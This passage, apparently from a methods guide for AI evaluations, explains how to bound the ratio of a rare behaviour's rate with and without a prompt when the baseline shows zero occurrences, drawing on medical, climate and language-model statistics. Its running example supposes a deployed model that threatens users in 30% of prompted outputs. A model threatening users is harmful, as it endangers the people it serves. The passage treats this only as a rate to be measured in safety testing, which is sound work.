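The upper bound is a cautious estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but if it overstates that rate, it understates the chance that a baby who tests positive has the disease. Winkler and colleagues drew on their knowledge of the test and on medical experts to choose the prior Beta(1, 999), which gave the posterior Beta(1, 13,999). They used the posterior mean, 1 in 14,000, because it is the probability that the next healthy baby tests positive. This gave a 5.3% chance of disease, about three times the figure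 from the upper bound.

The same reversal can happen with a prompt. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations with a deployed model contains the prompt from the running example, p1 is 30%, and an operator finds a threat in the logs. If the operator uses the upper confidence bound of 1.49% for p0, the probability that the conversation contained the prompt is 2%. If p0 is really 0.1%, the probability is 23%, and if p0 is 0.01%, it is 75%. An operator who treated the bound as the rate would probably look for the cause elsewhere.

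Whether a high value of p0 is cautious therefore depends on the claim. It is cautious for the claim that the model rarely threatens users without the prompt. It is also cautious for the claim that the prompt has a large effect, because a higher baseline makes the gap smaller, but not for the claim that the prompt is harmless. The same applies to priors. *Analysis of phase II methodologies for single-arm clinical trials with multiple endpoints* observes that the uniform prior is very optimistic when the outcome is a patient's response to treatment and very pessimistic when it is a toxic reaction.

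### Building a prior from related prompts or earlier models

An evaluator often has information about p0, such as the behaviour's rate on similar inputs. Reliability engineers use the same kind of information for equipment that has never failed. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) describe methods that estimate the prior from similar equipment, and say these often give more accurate posteriors than noninformative priors do.

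Empirical Bayes treats the rates on related prompts as draws from a beta distribution and fits its parameters, a and b, to them. The distribution's mean is a/(a + b), and its variance is mean × (1 − mean)/(a + b + 1). If the rates on related prompts average 0.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4%, the fitted prior is about Beta(0.25, 123.5), and the bound after 0 occurrences in 200 samples is 0.37%. The standard deviation must be that of the true rates. Observed rates vary more because each comes from a limited sample, so the evaluator must first subtract the sampling variance.

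If the evaluator has data from only one earlier model, they can add that model's counts to a default prior. Kerman advises always giving such data less than full weight, to allow for differences between studies. Suppose the previous version of the model showed the behaviour once in 2,000 outputs on the same input, and the default prior is uniform.

| Weight given to the earlier outputs | Prior | 95% bound from the prior alone | 95% bound after 0 of 200 |
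|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 1.48% |
| 10% | Beta(1.1, 200.9) | 1.57% | 0.79% |
| 50% | Beta(1.5, 1,000.5) | 0.39% | 0.32% |
| 100% | Beta(2, 2,000) | 0.24% | 0.22% |

Publishing the last two columns shows readers how much the prior contributes. With the previous model's outputs at full weight, the 200 new outputs lower the bound only from 0.24% to 0.22%, so the result depends almost entirely on the old outputs. A reader who doubts that those are relevant can use the first row instead.

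Kerman also recommends calculating the posterior for results that did not occur. If the new model had shown the behaviour in 5 of 200 outputs, or 2.5%, the full-weight prior would have given an upper bound of 0.54%, far below the observed rate. Few evaluators would accept that bound, so they should not accept the same prior when the count is zero. Giving the prior a weight of 10% would have produced a bound of 2.6%.

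Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, recommend robust priors, which leave more probability for values far from the earlier data, so the earlier data lose most of their influence when the new data conflict with them. For example, with a prior that is 90% Beta(2, 2,000) and 10% uniform, the uniform part has about 95% of the weight after 5 occurrences in 200 samples. After 0 in 200, however, it has less than 0.1% of the weight and the bound is still 0.22%, because a zero count is consistent with a prior concentrated near zero, even if that prior is wrong.

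The case for borrowing must therefore rest on how the earlier outputs were produced. The evaluator should have used the same grader, decoding settings and length limit for them, and should have had no reason to expect a higher rate from the new model. Choosing the related prompts because they had low rates would bias the prior, as would choosing the prior's weight after seeing the zero count. If the test is meant to find out whether further training has made the behaviour more common, a prior based on the old model assumes part of the answer. In that case, the main result should be the uniform-prior bound of 1.48%, and any lower figure should be reported beside it with the assumption it depends on.

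## From a bound on the baseline to a bound on the gap

Any upper bound on p0 gives a lower bound on the ratio p1/p0, because the ratio grows as the baseline rate shrinks. After 0 occurrences in 200 baseline outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p0 is about 1.5%. If p1 were exactly 30%, the ratio would be at least 30 / 1.5 = 20, and the log-ratio at least 3.0 nats.

The data support a ratio of "at least 20", not "about 20", because 20 is the smallest ratio the bound allows and occurs only if p0 is as high as the bound permits. The ratio is therefore a censored value, meaning it is known only to lie beyond a limit.

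### Why the counts give no upper limit

Suppose an evaluator's rule gives an upper limit of 1,000 on the ratio after these counts. If p1 is 30% and p0 is one in a million, the true ratio is 300,000. A set of 200 baseline outputs would then contain no occurrences 99.98% of the time, so the rule would give a wrong limit of around 1,000 in almost every experiment.

A higher limit has the same problem. The prompted count can take only 201 values, so the rule's limits for an empty baseline have a maximum. If p0 is small enough, the true ratio exceeds that maximum, and every limit the rule gives for an empty baseline is too low. As p0 shrinks further, the chance of an empty baseline approaches 100%. A rule that always gives a finite upper limit when the baseline is empty therefore cannot guarantee 95% coverage, or any coverage above zero.

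More baseline samples without an occurrence raise the lower limit on the ratio but leave the upper limit infinite. A finite upper limit requires either an occurrence in the baseline or information beyond the counts, such as the model's token probabilities. Even with one occurrence, the range is very wide. If the behaviour occurs in 1 of 200 baseline samples, the Clopper–Pearson limits on p0 are 0.013% and 2.75%. Dividing the limits on p1 by the opposite limits on p0 gives a ratio between about 9 and 2,900, with at least 90% confidence.

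Medical researchers often meet this problem. *Empirical Prior Distributions for Bayesian Meta-Analyses* (Bartoš, Otte and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22.7% of the meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes in the Cochrane database of medical reviews contain at least one zero count. The usual confidence interval for the odds ratio is undefined when a count is zero. *A New Confidence Interval for the Odds Ratio* (Zielińska-Kolasińska and Zieliński, 2019) proposes an interval with guaranteed coverage, whose upper end is infinite when only the comparison group has no events.

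Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, recommend inverting the ratio when the reference group has no events. The estimate of p0/p1 is then zero and its upper limit is finite, which avoids reporting an infinite value. "The baseline rate is at most 5% of the prompted rate" is equivalent to "the ratio is at least 20". They also object when researchers dismiss a sample as too small for any inference. A fall from 10% to 1% can count as strong evidence of an effect, so a fall from 10% to 0% in a study of the same size should not count as weaker evidence.

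### Allowing for uncertainty in both rates

The figure of 20 is calculated as if p1 were known, but p1 is also estimated from a sample. With 60 occurrences in 200 prompted outputs, the one-sided 97.5% lower bound on p1 is 23.7%. The 97.5% upper bound on p0 is 1.83%. Dividing the lower bound by the upper bound gives a ratio of at least 13, or a log-ratio of at least 2.56 nats.

This statement has 95% confidence, although each bound has 97.5%, because the two error rates add. If both bounds hold, the ratio must be at least 13, so the statement can be false only if p1 is below its bound or p0 is above its bound. Each of these happens in at most 2.5% of repeated experiments, so at least one happens in at most 5%. This is the Bonferroni inequality, which *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates* (Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2014) explains for readers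 who want to compare two published figures. Dividing two 95% bounds instead gives 24.7 / 1.49 = 16.6, but the inequality then guarantees only 90% confidence.

The bound of 13 is cautious because it divides one bound by another. When one of them fails narrowly, the other is usually loose enough that the quotient still holds. Assuming independence hardly helps, since it only lowers the limit on the chance that at least one bound fails from 5% to 4.94%. For two uncorrelated, equally precise estimates with normal errors, the ordinary interval for a difference is about 38% narrower than the Bonferroni one, based on figures from Fitzmaurice and colleagues. That correction is not available here because a zero count is far from normal.

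Dividing the error unevenly raises the lower bound on the ratio slightly. Most of the uncertainty is in p0, so the evaluator could allow a 4% error for p0 and 1% for p1. The upper bound on p0 is then 1.60% and the lower bound on p1 is 22.7%, so the ratio is at least 14.2. The evaluator has to choose the division before seeing the counts.

Melding gives a much tighter bound. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) describes the method, which uses the Clopper–Pearson limits at every confidence level instead of one. For 0 of 200, the upper limits on p0 follow a Beta(1, 200) distribution. For 60 of 200, the lower limits on p1 follow a Beta(60, 141) distribution. The evaluator repeatedly draws a value from each distribution and divides the p1 value by the p0 value. The 5th percentile of these ratios, 19.7, is the one-sided 95% lower bound on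 the ratio p1/p0.

The method computes the upper limit from the lower limits on p0. When the count is zero, these are zero at every confidence level, so every quotient is infinite. The lower limit has a slightly weaker guarantee than the Bonferroni bound. Fay, Proschan and Brittain, who invented the method, conjectured that its coverage never falls below the stated level. Extensive numerical checks support the conjecture, but Fay and Hunsberger say it has not yet been rigorously proved.

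If p1 were known to be 30%, the exact bound on p0 would raise the melded bound from 19.7 to only 20.2, so even unlimited prompted samples could add only 0.5. More baseline samples would raise it much further. If the evaluator had split the same 400 outputs into 100 prompted and 300 baseline, and seen 30 and 0 occurrences, the melded bound would have been about 29.

### Score intervals for the ratio

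Koopman's interval (1984) approaches the ratio directly. For each candidate ratio R, it asks how badly the data fit the best pair of rates with exactly that ratio. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among all pairs with p1 = R × p0, find the one that makes the observed counts most probable.
2. Measure the distance between the observed and expected counts with Pearson's chi-square statistic. With x1 and x0 occurrences, this is (x1 − n1p1)² / (n1p1(1 − p1)) + (x0 − n0p0)² / (n0p0(1 − p0)).
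3. Keep R in the 95% interval if the statistic is at most 3.84, which is 1.96 squared.

Like the Wilson interval, the method takes the variance from the candidate rates, so a zero count causes no division by zero.

| Candidate ratio R | Best-fitting p1 | Best-fitting p0 | Statistic | In the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.9% | 2.79% | 6.17 | No |
| 15.9 | 28.7% | 1.80% | 3.84 | At the limit |
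| 100 | 29.8% | 0.298% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 30.0% | 0.003% | 0.006 | Yes |

At a ratio of 10, the best-fitting rates predict 5.6 baseline occurrences, but none were observed. As R grows, the prediction approaches zero and the fit keeps improving, so the interval excludes no large ratio and runs from 15.9 to infinity. Miettinen and Nurminen (1985) use the same statistic with the variance multiplied by N/(N − 1), where N is the total number of outputs. With 400 outputs, the lower limit is again 15.9.

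*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) gives the best-fitting rates in closed form, so only the final search over R has to be done numerically. Some implementations have to set the unbounded end of the interval explicitly. For example, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which applies Koopman's method to document searches, assigns the extreme value to one end whenever the relevant count is zero.

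Climate scientists have tested these intervals on a problem with the same structure. They run a climate model with and without human greenhouse gas emissions and count how often an extreme event occurs in each set of runs. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (Paciorek, Stone and Wehner, 2017) compared ten methods on 5,000 simulated datasets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, event rate and true ratio. With 100 runs per condition, the lower limits from Koopman's method were generally conservative, while those from two of the bootstrap methods and the likelihood-ratio method exceeded the true ratio too often. The largest true ratio was 16, so the simulations are weak evidence of how the methods perform on much larger effects.

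The likelihood-ratio method also works with a zero count and gives attractively high limits, but it calls for caution. It keeps every ratio whose best-fitting rates make the data nearly as probable as the unrestricted best fit does, and the cut-off that defines "nearly" is correct only in large samples.

| Method, for 60 of 200 against 0 of 200 | One-sided 95% lower bound on the ratio | Lower end of the two-sided 95% interval |
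|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson bounds divided, error split equally | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Melded | 19.7 | 16.0 |
| Koopman score | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 44 | 31 |

The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval should exceed the true ratio at most 2.5% of the time. Suppose p1 is 30% and p0 is 1.2%, so the ratio is 25. The behaviour is then absent from the baseline samples in 9% of experiments, and in nearly all of those the likelihood-ratio limit is above 25. Koopman's one-sided bound of 22.5 is also a little suspect, because it is higher than the 20.2 that follows from the exact bound on p0 with p1 known. The melded bound is safer for a one-sided statement, while the two methods agree for a two-sided interval.

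### Fisher's exact test answers a different question

An evaluator may report a p-value from Fisher's exact test beside the infinite ratio, as though it measured the size of the effect. The test asks only whether the data are compatible with equal rates. It takes the total number of occurrences as fixed, here 60 among 400 outputs. If the prompt made no difference, any 60 of the 400 outputs would be equally likely to be the ones that show the behaviour. The chance that all 60 fall in the prompted half is

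C(200, 60) / C(400, 60) ≈ 5 × 10^−21,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Equal rates are out of the question.

The p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. With 6 of 20 against 0 of 20, the observed shares are the same as before, but the one-sided p-value is 0.010. With 6 of 200 against 0 of 200, the one-sided p-value is 0.015. The estimated ratio is again infinite, but its melded 95% interval starts at only 1.2. With 200 outputs in each condition and no occurrences in the baseline, six is the smallest prompted count that gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05; five gives 0.061.

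The estimated ratio can therefore be infinite even when there is no convincing evidence of an effect. Paciorek and colleagues found this for the Texas heatwave of 2011. Temperatures as extreme as those observed occurred in 2 of 400 model runs with human emissions and in none of 400 without. Koopman's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to infinity, so it includes a ratio of one, which would mean no effect. For a milder threshold, the counts were 43 and 0, and the interval starts at 16. Still milder thresholds produced occurrences in both sets of runs, and the estimated ratios were finite, ranging from 43 down to 4. An evaluator can also get a finite ratio by counting milder forms of a behaviour, such as hostile remarks as well as threats, provided the report says that the ratio is for the milder behaviour.

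Fisher's reasoning can produce an interval for the odds ratio, because once the total is fixed, the distribution of the prompted count depends only on the odds ratio, as Fay and Hunsberger explain. For the running example, the two-sided 95% interval starts at about 22. This is not a stronger result than the score interval's lower limit of 15.9 for the ratio of the rates. When p0 is tiny and p1 is 30%, the odds ratio is about 1/0.7, or 1.4, times that ratio, so the two limits describe nearly the same rates. A melded interval for the ratio always agrees with Fisher's test, since it excludes a ratio of one exactly when a one-sided Fisher p-value is at or below the interval's error allowance.

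If the behaviour appears in neither condition, the p-value is 1 and the interval for the ratio runs from zero to infinity. This matters when an evaluator pools many test inputs, some of which never show the behaviour with or without the prompt. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, trace the dispute over such cases to a 2007 analysis of the diabetes drug Avandia. In 25 of its 48 trials, nobody in either group died of cardiovascular disease, and the method used effectively discarded those trials. Chen and colleagues argue that these trials do carry information when all trials share one odds ratio, and they construct an interval that includes them. The assumption of a single odds ratio will often be implausible for a varied set of test inputs.

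### Why the difference is well determined

For the difference p1 − p0, the same counts give an ordinary two-sided interval. Newcombe's method (1998) starts with the Wilson interval for each rate. These run from 24.1% to 36.7% for the prompted condition and from 0% to 1.88% for the baseline. The lower limit for the difference combines the two distances that could make it smaller, from 30% down to 24.1% and from 0% up to 1.88%:

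30 − √(5.93² + 1.88²) = 23.8 points.

The upper limit uses the distances in the opposite directions, 6.68 points for p1 and zero for p0, which gives 36.7 points. Newcombe's interval is therefore about 24 to 37 points.

The baseline has little effect on the lower limit, which would be 24.1 points instead of 23.8 without the baseline's 1.88 points. The choice of method also matters little. The melded interval runs from about 23 to 37 points, and subtracting the two 97.5% Clopper–Pearson bounds gives a difference of at least 21.9 points with 95% confidence.

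Because the difference subtracts p0, varying p0 between zero and 1.83% changes it by at most 1.83 points. In the ratio, p0 is the divisor, so each halving of p0 doubles the result and adds 0.69 nats to its logarithm. Since p0 can be halved any number of times without reaching zero, the ratio and its logarithm can grow without limit.

The upper limit is missing because the ratio divides by the rate of the rarer outcome. An evaluator could instead compare the shares of outputs without the behaviour, which are 100% in the baseline and 70% with the prompt. Their ratio is 1.43, and the earlier limits put it between about 1.3 and 1.6. Fay and Hunsberger show the same asymmetry in a drug trial where 67 of 69 treated patients and 10 of 63 untreated patients cleared a parasite. Treated patients were 6.1 times as likely to clear it, but untreated patients were 29 times as likely to remain infected.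 The difference between the two groups' rates is the same size whichever outcome is counted.

Some intervals for the difference suit this case badly even though their coverage is guaranteed. *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (2019) proposes one that depends only on the sample sizes and the observed difference, so it would be the same for 60 and 0 occurrences as for 130 and 70. The usual standard error is 3.2 points for the first pair and 4.8 for the second, so the interval leaves out useful information when one share is zero.

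*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* describes an existing recommendation to report only the absolute difference when a study has zero events. This is safe, but it hides large differences between baseline rates. If the behaviour occurs 30% of the time with the prompt, baseline rates of 1% and one in a billion give differences of 29 and 30 points. Yet a service that produces a million outputs a day would show the behaviour 10,000 times a day at the first baseline rate and about once in three years at the second. Bartoš and colleagues note that relative measures are more popular in medicine because they are less sensitive to the baseline rate, while others argue that differences convey the clinical impact better. A lower bound on the ratio keeps some of the relative information without claiming an exact ratio, which cannot be estimated from the counts.

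### The Bayesian interval for the ratio

A Bayesian analysis does give the ratio a finite upper end. With p1 held at 30%, dividing 0.30 by each quantile of the posterior for p0 gives a quantile of the posterior for p1/p0. The table uses three of the beta priors already introduced.

| Prior for p0 | 2.5% point of the ratio | Median | 97.5% point | Posterior mean of the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
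| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 16 | 87 | 2,400 | 4.7 nats |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 24 | 264 | 120,000 | 6.1 nats |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 61 | 100,000 | 10^18 | 14.5 nats |

The lower ends differ by a factor of about four, and the upper ends by a factor of more than 10^14. Letting p1 vary according to its own posterior barely changes the interval, which still runs from about 16 to 2,400 with uniform priors for both rates.

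The lower end under the uniform prior is close to the melded limit because the posterior for p0, Beta(1, 201), nearly matches the Beta(1, 200) that melding uses there. For the upper end, melding sets p0 to exactly zero, while the Bayesian analysis still uses Beta(1, 201), so the figure of 2,400 reflects the prior.

The posterior mean of the ratio is infinite under all three priors. To get the mean of 1/p0, divide the posterior density by p and take the area under the resulting curve. For a Beta(a, b) posterior, that curve behaves like p^(a−2) near zero, so the area is infinite when a is at most 1, as it is under all three priors. Software will still print a number, because any finite set of simulated values has a finite average. Under the uniform prior, that average tends to rise by about 140 with every tenfold increase in the number of draws, so the reported value depends on how long the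 evaluator runs the simulation.

The mean of the log-ratio is finite, but it depends on the prior. In the table, the means under the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by 1.4 nats, a factor of four, and more clean baseline samples never close that gap. Nor do they narrow the interval on the log scale. With 10,000 clean baseline samples, the interval under the uniform prior would run from about 810 to 120,000. Both ends rise by the same factor of 50, so the interval stays about 5 nats wide. Under the Jeffreys prior, it stays about 8.5 nats wide.

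A prior on the ratio can distort the interval more. Möller and Ahrenfeldt tried a regression model that gives the log-ratio a normal prior with a variance of 10,000, which looks very vague. They applied it to the ratio of 0 of 200 to 20 of 200. The upper end of the 95% interval was about 200 times lower than with uniform priors on the two rates. The log of a zero ratio is minus infinity, and such a wide prior does little to stop the zero count from pulling the posterior towards it. They advise putting the priors on the two rates instead.

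Chen and colleagues quote a harsher criticism, that Bayesian analyses of rare events "may raise more questions than they settle". This is too strong for the lower limit, because the uniform prior gives almost the same answer as methods that use no prior. It is fair for the upper limit, unless the evaluator has information about how rare the behaviour is without the prompt.

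## Pseudocounts, floors and caps in place of the zero

Lower bounds are awkward to rank, plot or average, so many evaluators replace the baseline's zero with a small positive number and report the resulting ratio. Some add a pseudocount, such as 1 or 0.5, to the observed counts before dividing. Others set a floor, a minimum probability that replaces any lower estimate. The table shows both methods applied to the running example of 60 occurrences in 200 prompted outputs and none in 200 baseline outputs.

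| Treatment of the zero | Baseline rate used | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 0.50% | 61 | 4.11 nats |
| Add 0.5 | 0.25% | 121 | 4.80 nats |
| Add 0.01 | 0.005% | 6,001 | 8.70 nats |
| Floor of 10^−6 | 0.0001% | 300,000 | 12.6 nats |
| Floor of 10^−12 | 10^−10 % | 3 × 10^11 | 26.4 nats |

Every row uses the same 400 outputs. The largest ratio is about five billion times the smallest, and that difference comes entirely from the evaluator's choice of constant.

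### What a pseudocount assumes

Additive smoothing estimates a rate as

(x + k) / (n + 2k),

where x is the number of occurrences in n samples and k is the pseudocount. The denominator grows by 2k because the evaluator adds k to the outputs with the behaviour and k to those without it. Setting k to 1 gives add-one or Laplace smoothing, and setting it to 0.5 gives add-half smoothing, which medical statisticians call a continuity correction.

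Each of these estimates is the posterior mean under a Beta(k, k) prior, which leads to a Beta(x + k, n − x + k) posterior, so choosing a pseudocount means choosing a prior. Add-one corresponds to the uniform prior, and add-half to the Jeffreys prior. *Confidence Interval of Probability Estimator of Laplace Smoothing* (Kikuchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2017) derives the uniform case in full.

A ratio of two posterior means is also an odd summary of the ratio's posterior distribution. Under the uniform prior, the ratio of means is 61, well below the posterior median of about 87.

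When both samples are the same size and the baseline count is zero, the denominators cancel and the smoothed ratio is

(x1 + k) / k = 1 + x1/k,

where x1 is the prompted count. Halving k almost doubles the ratio. The number of samples has dropped out, so 60 of 200 against 0 of 200 gives the same 121 as 60 of 20,000 against 0 of 20,000.

The result also depends on how finely the grader sorts the outputs. Suppose the grader distinguishes four kinds of threat and the evaluator adds 1 to the count of each kind. The baseline total is then 4 and the prompted total is 64, so the ratio for threats of any kind is 16 instead of 61.

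Kikuchi and colleagues wanted an interval that excludes zero because a single zero probability disables the text classifier they had in mind. For 0 of 1,000, their 95% interval is 0.002% to 0.367%. The upper end is almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.368%, but the lower end is positive only because of the prior.

### Why statisticians add one half

Adding 0.5 to every count is meant to reduce bias in the logarithm of a rate. Because the logarithm is curved, a count below its expected value lowers the logarithm more than a count equally far above raises it. The average of ln(x/n), excluding zero counts, is therefore too low by about (1 − p) / (2np). Adding k to every count raises the average by about k/(np), so when p is small, the two errors roughly cancel at k = 0.5.

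Adding 0.5 to the counts cancels nearly all the bias in the estimated log rate when the behaviour is moderately common. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (Wei, He and Tong, 2021) cites a 1986 result by Pettigrew, Gart and Thomas that ln[(x + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] is an unbiased estimate of ln p apart from terms that shrink like 1/n². Using the same correction in both conditions makes the log-ratio nearly unbiased too.

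But the derivation assumes that the count fluctuates modestly around np, which makes no sense when np is far below one. The count is then almost always zero, so the estimate for 200 samples is almost always 0.5/200.5, or 0.25%, whatever the true rate. The table shows the average error for n0 = 200.

| True baseline rate p0 | Expected occurrences, n0 × p0 | Average overstatement of ln p0 | As a factor |
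|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | under 0.01 nats | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.03 nats | 1.03 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.17 nats | 1.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.12 nats | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 3.24 nats | 25 |
| One in a billion | 0.0000002 | 14.7 nats | 2.5 million |

The prompted condition has about 60 expected occurrences and adds almost no bias, so the log-ratio is too low by the amounts in the third column. The correction works well when the baseline has two expected occurrences, but at 0.02 it is off by a factor of 25. An evaluator who has seen no occurrences in the baseline can't tell which row applies.

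Add-half can also overstate the ratio, so it isn't a safe choice and 121 isn't a lower bound. Zero occurrences in 200 baseline samples are compatible with a rate of 1%, which would make the true ratio 30.

### The interval around the smoothed ratio

Software usually prints an approximate interval beside the smoothed ratio. Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates*, give the usual formula for the variance of a log-ratio, which divides by each count and so fails at zero. With 0.5 added to each count and each sample size, it becomes

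1/(x1 + 0.5) − 1/(n1 + 0.5) + 1/(x0 + 0.5) − 1/(n0 + 0.5).

In the running example, the variance is 0.017 − 0.005 + 2 − 0.005 = 2.007, so the standard error is 1.42 nats. The 95% interval is 4.80 ± 2.78 nats, which corresponds to a ratio between about 7.5 and 1,900.

The 2 in that sum is 1/0.5, the reciprocal of the pseudocount, so nearly all of the stated uncertainty comes from a number the evaluator made up. Adding 1 instead gives an interval of 8.5 to 440, and adding 0.1 gives 1.2 to about 300,000. Adding 0.05 raises the estimated ratio to 1,201 but widens the interval enough to include 1, which would mean no effect. Yet Fisher's test on the same counts gives very strong evidence against equal rates.

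Neither end of the add-half interval is much use. The lower end, 7.5, is weaker than the lower limit of about 16 from methods that leave the zero unchanged. The data don't support the upper end, 1,900, because a baseline with no occurrences sets no upper limit on the ratio.

Nakagawa and colleagues describe a variant for ratios in which the analyst adds 0.5 only to counts of zero. This leaves the other estimates unchanged, but it puts counts of zero and one only half an occurrence apart. The ratio falls from about 121 to 60 when the baseline count goes from zero to one, compared with a fall from 121 to 40 when the analyst adds 0.5 to every count.

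### Two ways the smoothed ratio misleads

Suppose the evaluator repeats the test with 2,000 outputs per condition, and the behaviour occurs in 600 prompted outputs and no baseline outputs. Neither observed rate has changed, but the add-half ratio rises from 121 to 1,201.

A larger clean baseline justifies a higher lower bound on the ratio. But readers take 121 and 1,201 for estimates of the prompt's effect, and an estimate shouldn't grow tenfold because someone collected more samples. The problem is worst when comparing prompts. A prompt that produces the behaviour in 300 of 2,000 outputs (15%) would get a smoothed ratio of 601 against a baseline of the same size with no occurrences, while the prompt in the running example produces the behaviour twice as often and gets 121.

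The other failure can arise even when the behaviour never occurs in either sample. If none of 100 baseline outputs and none of 1,000 prompted outputs show the behaviour, add-half smoothing estimates the baseline rate as 0.5/101 and the prompted rate as 0.5/1,001. The ratio of the prompted rate to the baseline rate is then 0.10, so the prompt appears to have made the behaviour ten times rarer.

Evaluators are more likely to have a larger sample for the baseline than for each prompt, because they can reuse one baseline to test many prompts. With 1,000 baseline outputs and 100 per prompt, every prompt that never produces the behaviour appears to increase it tenfold. The interval around each estimate is wide enough to include no effect, but averaging the log-ratios discards these intervals.

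This has happened in published medical data. Wei and colleagues re-analysed seven studies of physical distancing and COVID-19, two of which recorded no infections in either group. One of these two had 50 people at the greater distance and 76 at the lesser, and they estimated a relative risk of 1.51. That is nearly the ratio of 76 to 50, so the apparent 51% increase in risk comes entirely from the group sizes.

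### Evidence on the choice of constant

Medical statisticians have compared constants because the usual methods of combining trials need a finite effect from each one. Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert (2004), in *What to Add to Nothing?*, simulated meta-analyses of rare events in which the two groups of a trial could differ in size. They compared a fixed correction with one based on the sizes of the groups and one based on the pooled effect in the trials that had events. Both alternatives beat the fixed correction in nearly all situations. Logistic regression, which doesn't need a correction, was almost unbiased throughout.

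StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula for the correction based on group size. If R is the size of the control group divided by the size of the treatment group, the analyst adds 1/(R + 1) to the treatment counts and R/(R + 1) to the control counts. The two corrections sum to 1 and are proportional to the group sizes. For 100 baseline and 1,000 prompted outputs, R is 0.1, so the correction is 0.09 for the baseline and 0.91 for the prompted condition. With these corrections, the estimated ratio is exactly 1 if neither condition shows the behaviour.

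This removes the false tenfold change. It does not help when the baseline has no occurrences and the prompted condition has many, because with equal sample sizes each correction is 0.5 and the ratio is again 121.

Wei and colleagues tested estimators of 1/p, which is undefined when the observed rate is zero. They simulated a million datasets for each combination of rates from 2% to 98% and sample sizes of 10, 50 and 200. Estimators that added 0.5 performed erratically, especially in the larger samples, but those that added 1 were reliable in most settings.

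The argument for 0.5 applies to the logarithm, so this doesn't contradict it. With 200 samples and a rate of 2%, adding 0.5 to both the count and the sample size on average overestimates 1/p by 20%, while adding 1 to both on average underestimates it by 1.7%. The better constant depends on whether the evaluator averages ratios or log-ratios.

In this form, the add-one estimate of 1/p, (n + 1) / (x + 1), is too low on average by a fraction of exactly (1 − p)^(n+1), which is the chance that n + 1 samples would contain no occurrences. Wei and colleagues give the example of 10 samples and a rate of 2%, where the estimate is on average 80% too low. With 200 samples, it is 13% too low at a rate of 1%, 82% too low at 0.1% and 98% too low at 0.01%.

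Wei and colleagues looked for the pseudocount that removes the bias and found that it depends on the true rate p, which the evaluator doesn't know. When np is far below one, the ideal pseudocount is roughly np, so for 200 samples and a rate of 0.01% it is about 0.02. Their practical method uses an estimate of p from the data. For a zero count in 200 samples, that estimate is 14%, which makes the pseudocount practically 1. In the running example, the method gives a ratio of 61, the same as add-one.

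They also repeat a proof that no estimator of 1/p is unbiased for every p. The expected value of any estimate based on n samples is a polynomial in p, and 1/p is not a polynomial. As p approaches zero, the expected value approaches the finite number the estimator assigns to a zero count, while 1/p grows without limit.

In the COVID-19 analysis, the choice of constant affected single studies much more than the combined result. One study recorded no infections at the greater distance, and its relative risk was 0.02 with the half correction and 0.04 with the new estimator. Across all seven studies, the combined relative risks were 0.22 and 0.25. An evaluator reporting a single prompt has no other studies to reduce the effect of the constant.

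*Why add anything to nothing?* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2009) instead proposes changing the measure to the arcsine difference, arcsin √p1 − arcsin √p0. It is defined at zero, and its standard error depends almost entirely on the sample sizes. For the running example it is 0.58, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.68. However, it is hard to interpret and changes little with how rare the baseline behaviour is. With p1 at 30%, it is 0.48 for a baseline rate of 1% and 0.58 for a rate of one in a billion.

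### Evidence from language modelling

Computational linguists had to deal with zero counts long before chatbots existed. Their models predicted each word from the one or two words before it, using counts from a body of text, and most possible word sequences never occur in any given text. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, gives an example with a three-sentence text in which "read" never follows "Moby". The estimated probability of "Moby read a book" is a product that includes this zero, so the sentence gets probability zero. A speech recogniser using that model could never transcribe the sentence, even from clear speech.

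Adding 1 to the count of every word pair gives the sentence a probability of 0.00003. It also lowers the probability of "John read a book" from 0.06 to 0.0001, even though all of its word pairs occur in the text. Chen considers both new probabilities more reasonable than the originals for a model built on three sentences.

*Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) reports tests of the add-one method by Gale and Church (1994) on a body of linguistic data. For items that did occur, add-one was always much less accurate than the raw proportion, and some estimates were wrong by a factor of several thousand. Gale and Church also showed that add-one is roughly accurate only for data that meet quite implausible numerical constraints.

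The errors are so large because the evaluator adds 1 to the count of every possible item. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times, one particular word follows it 500 times, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Add-one changes the estimate from 50% to 501/51,000, or about 1%, because the 50,000 added occurrences far outnumber the 1,000 real ones.

A yes-or-no grader creates only two categories, so add-one smoothing doesn't do this damage to the prompted rate, which moves only from 30% to 30.2%. It would do the damage if an evaluator sorted outputs into hundreds of behaviours and smoothed them all together. Even with two categories, though, the figure given to an item with no occurrences is arbitrary.

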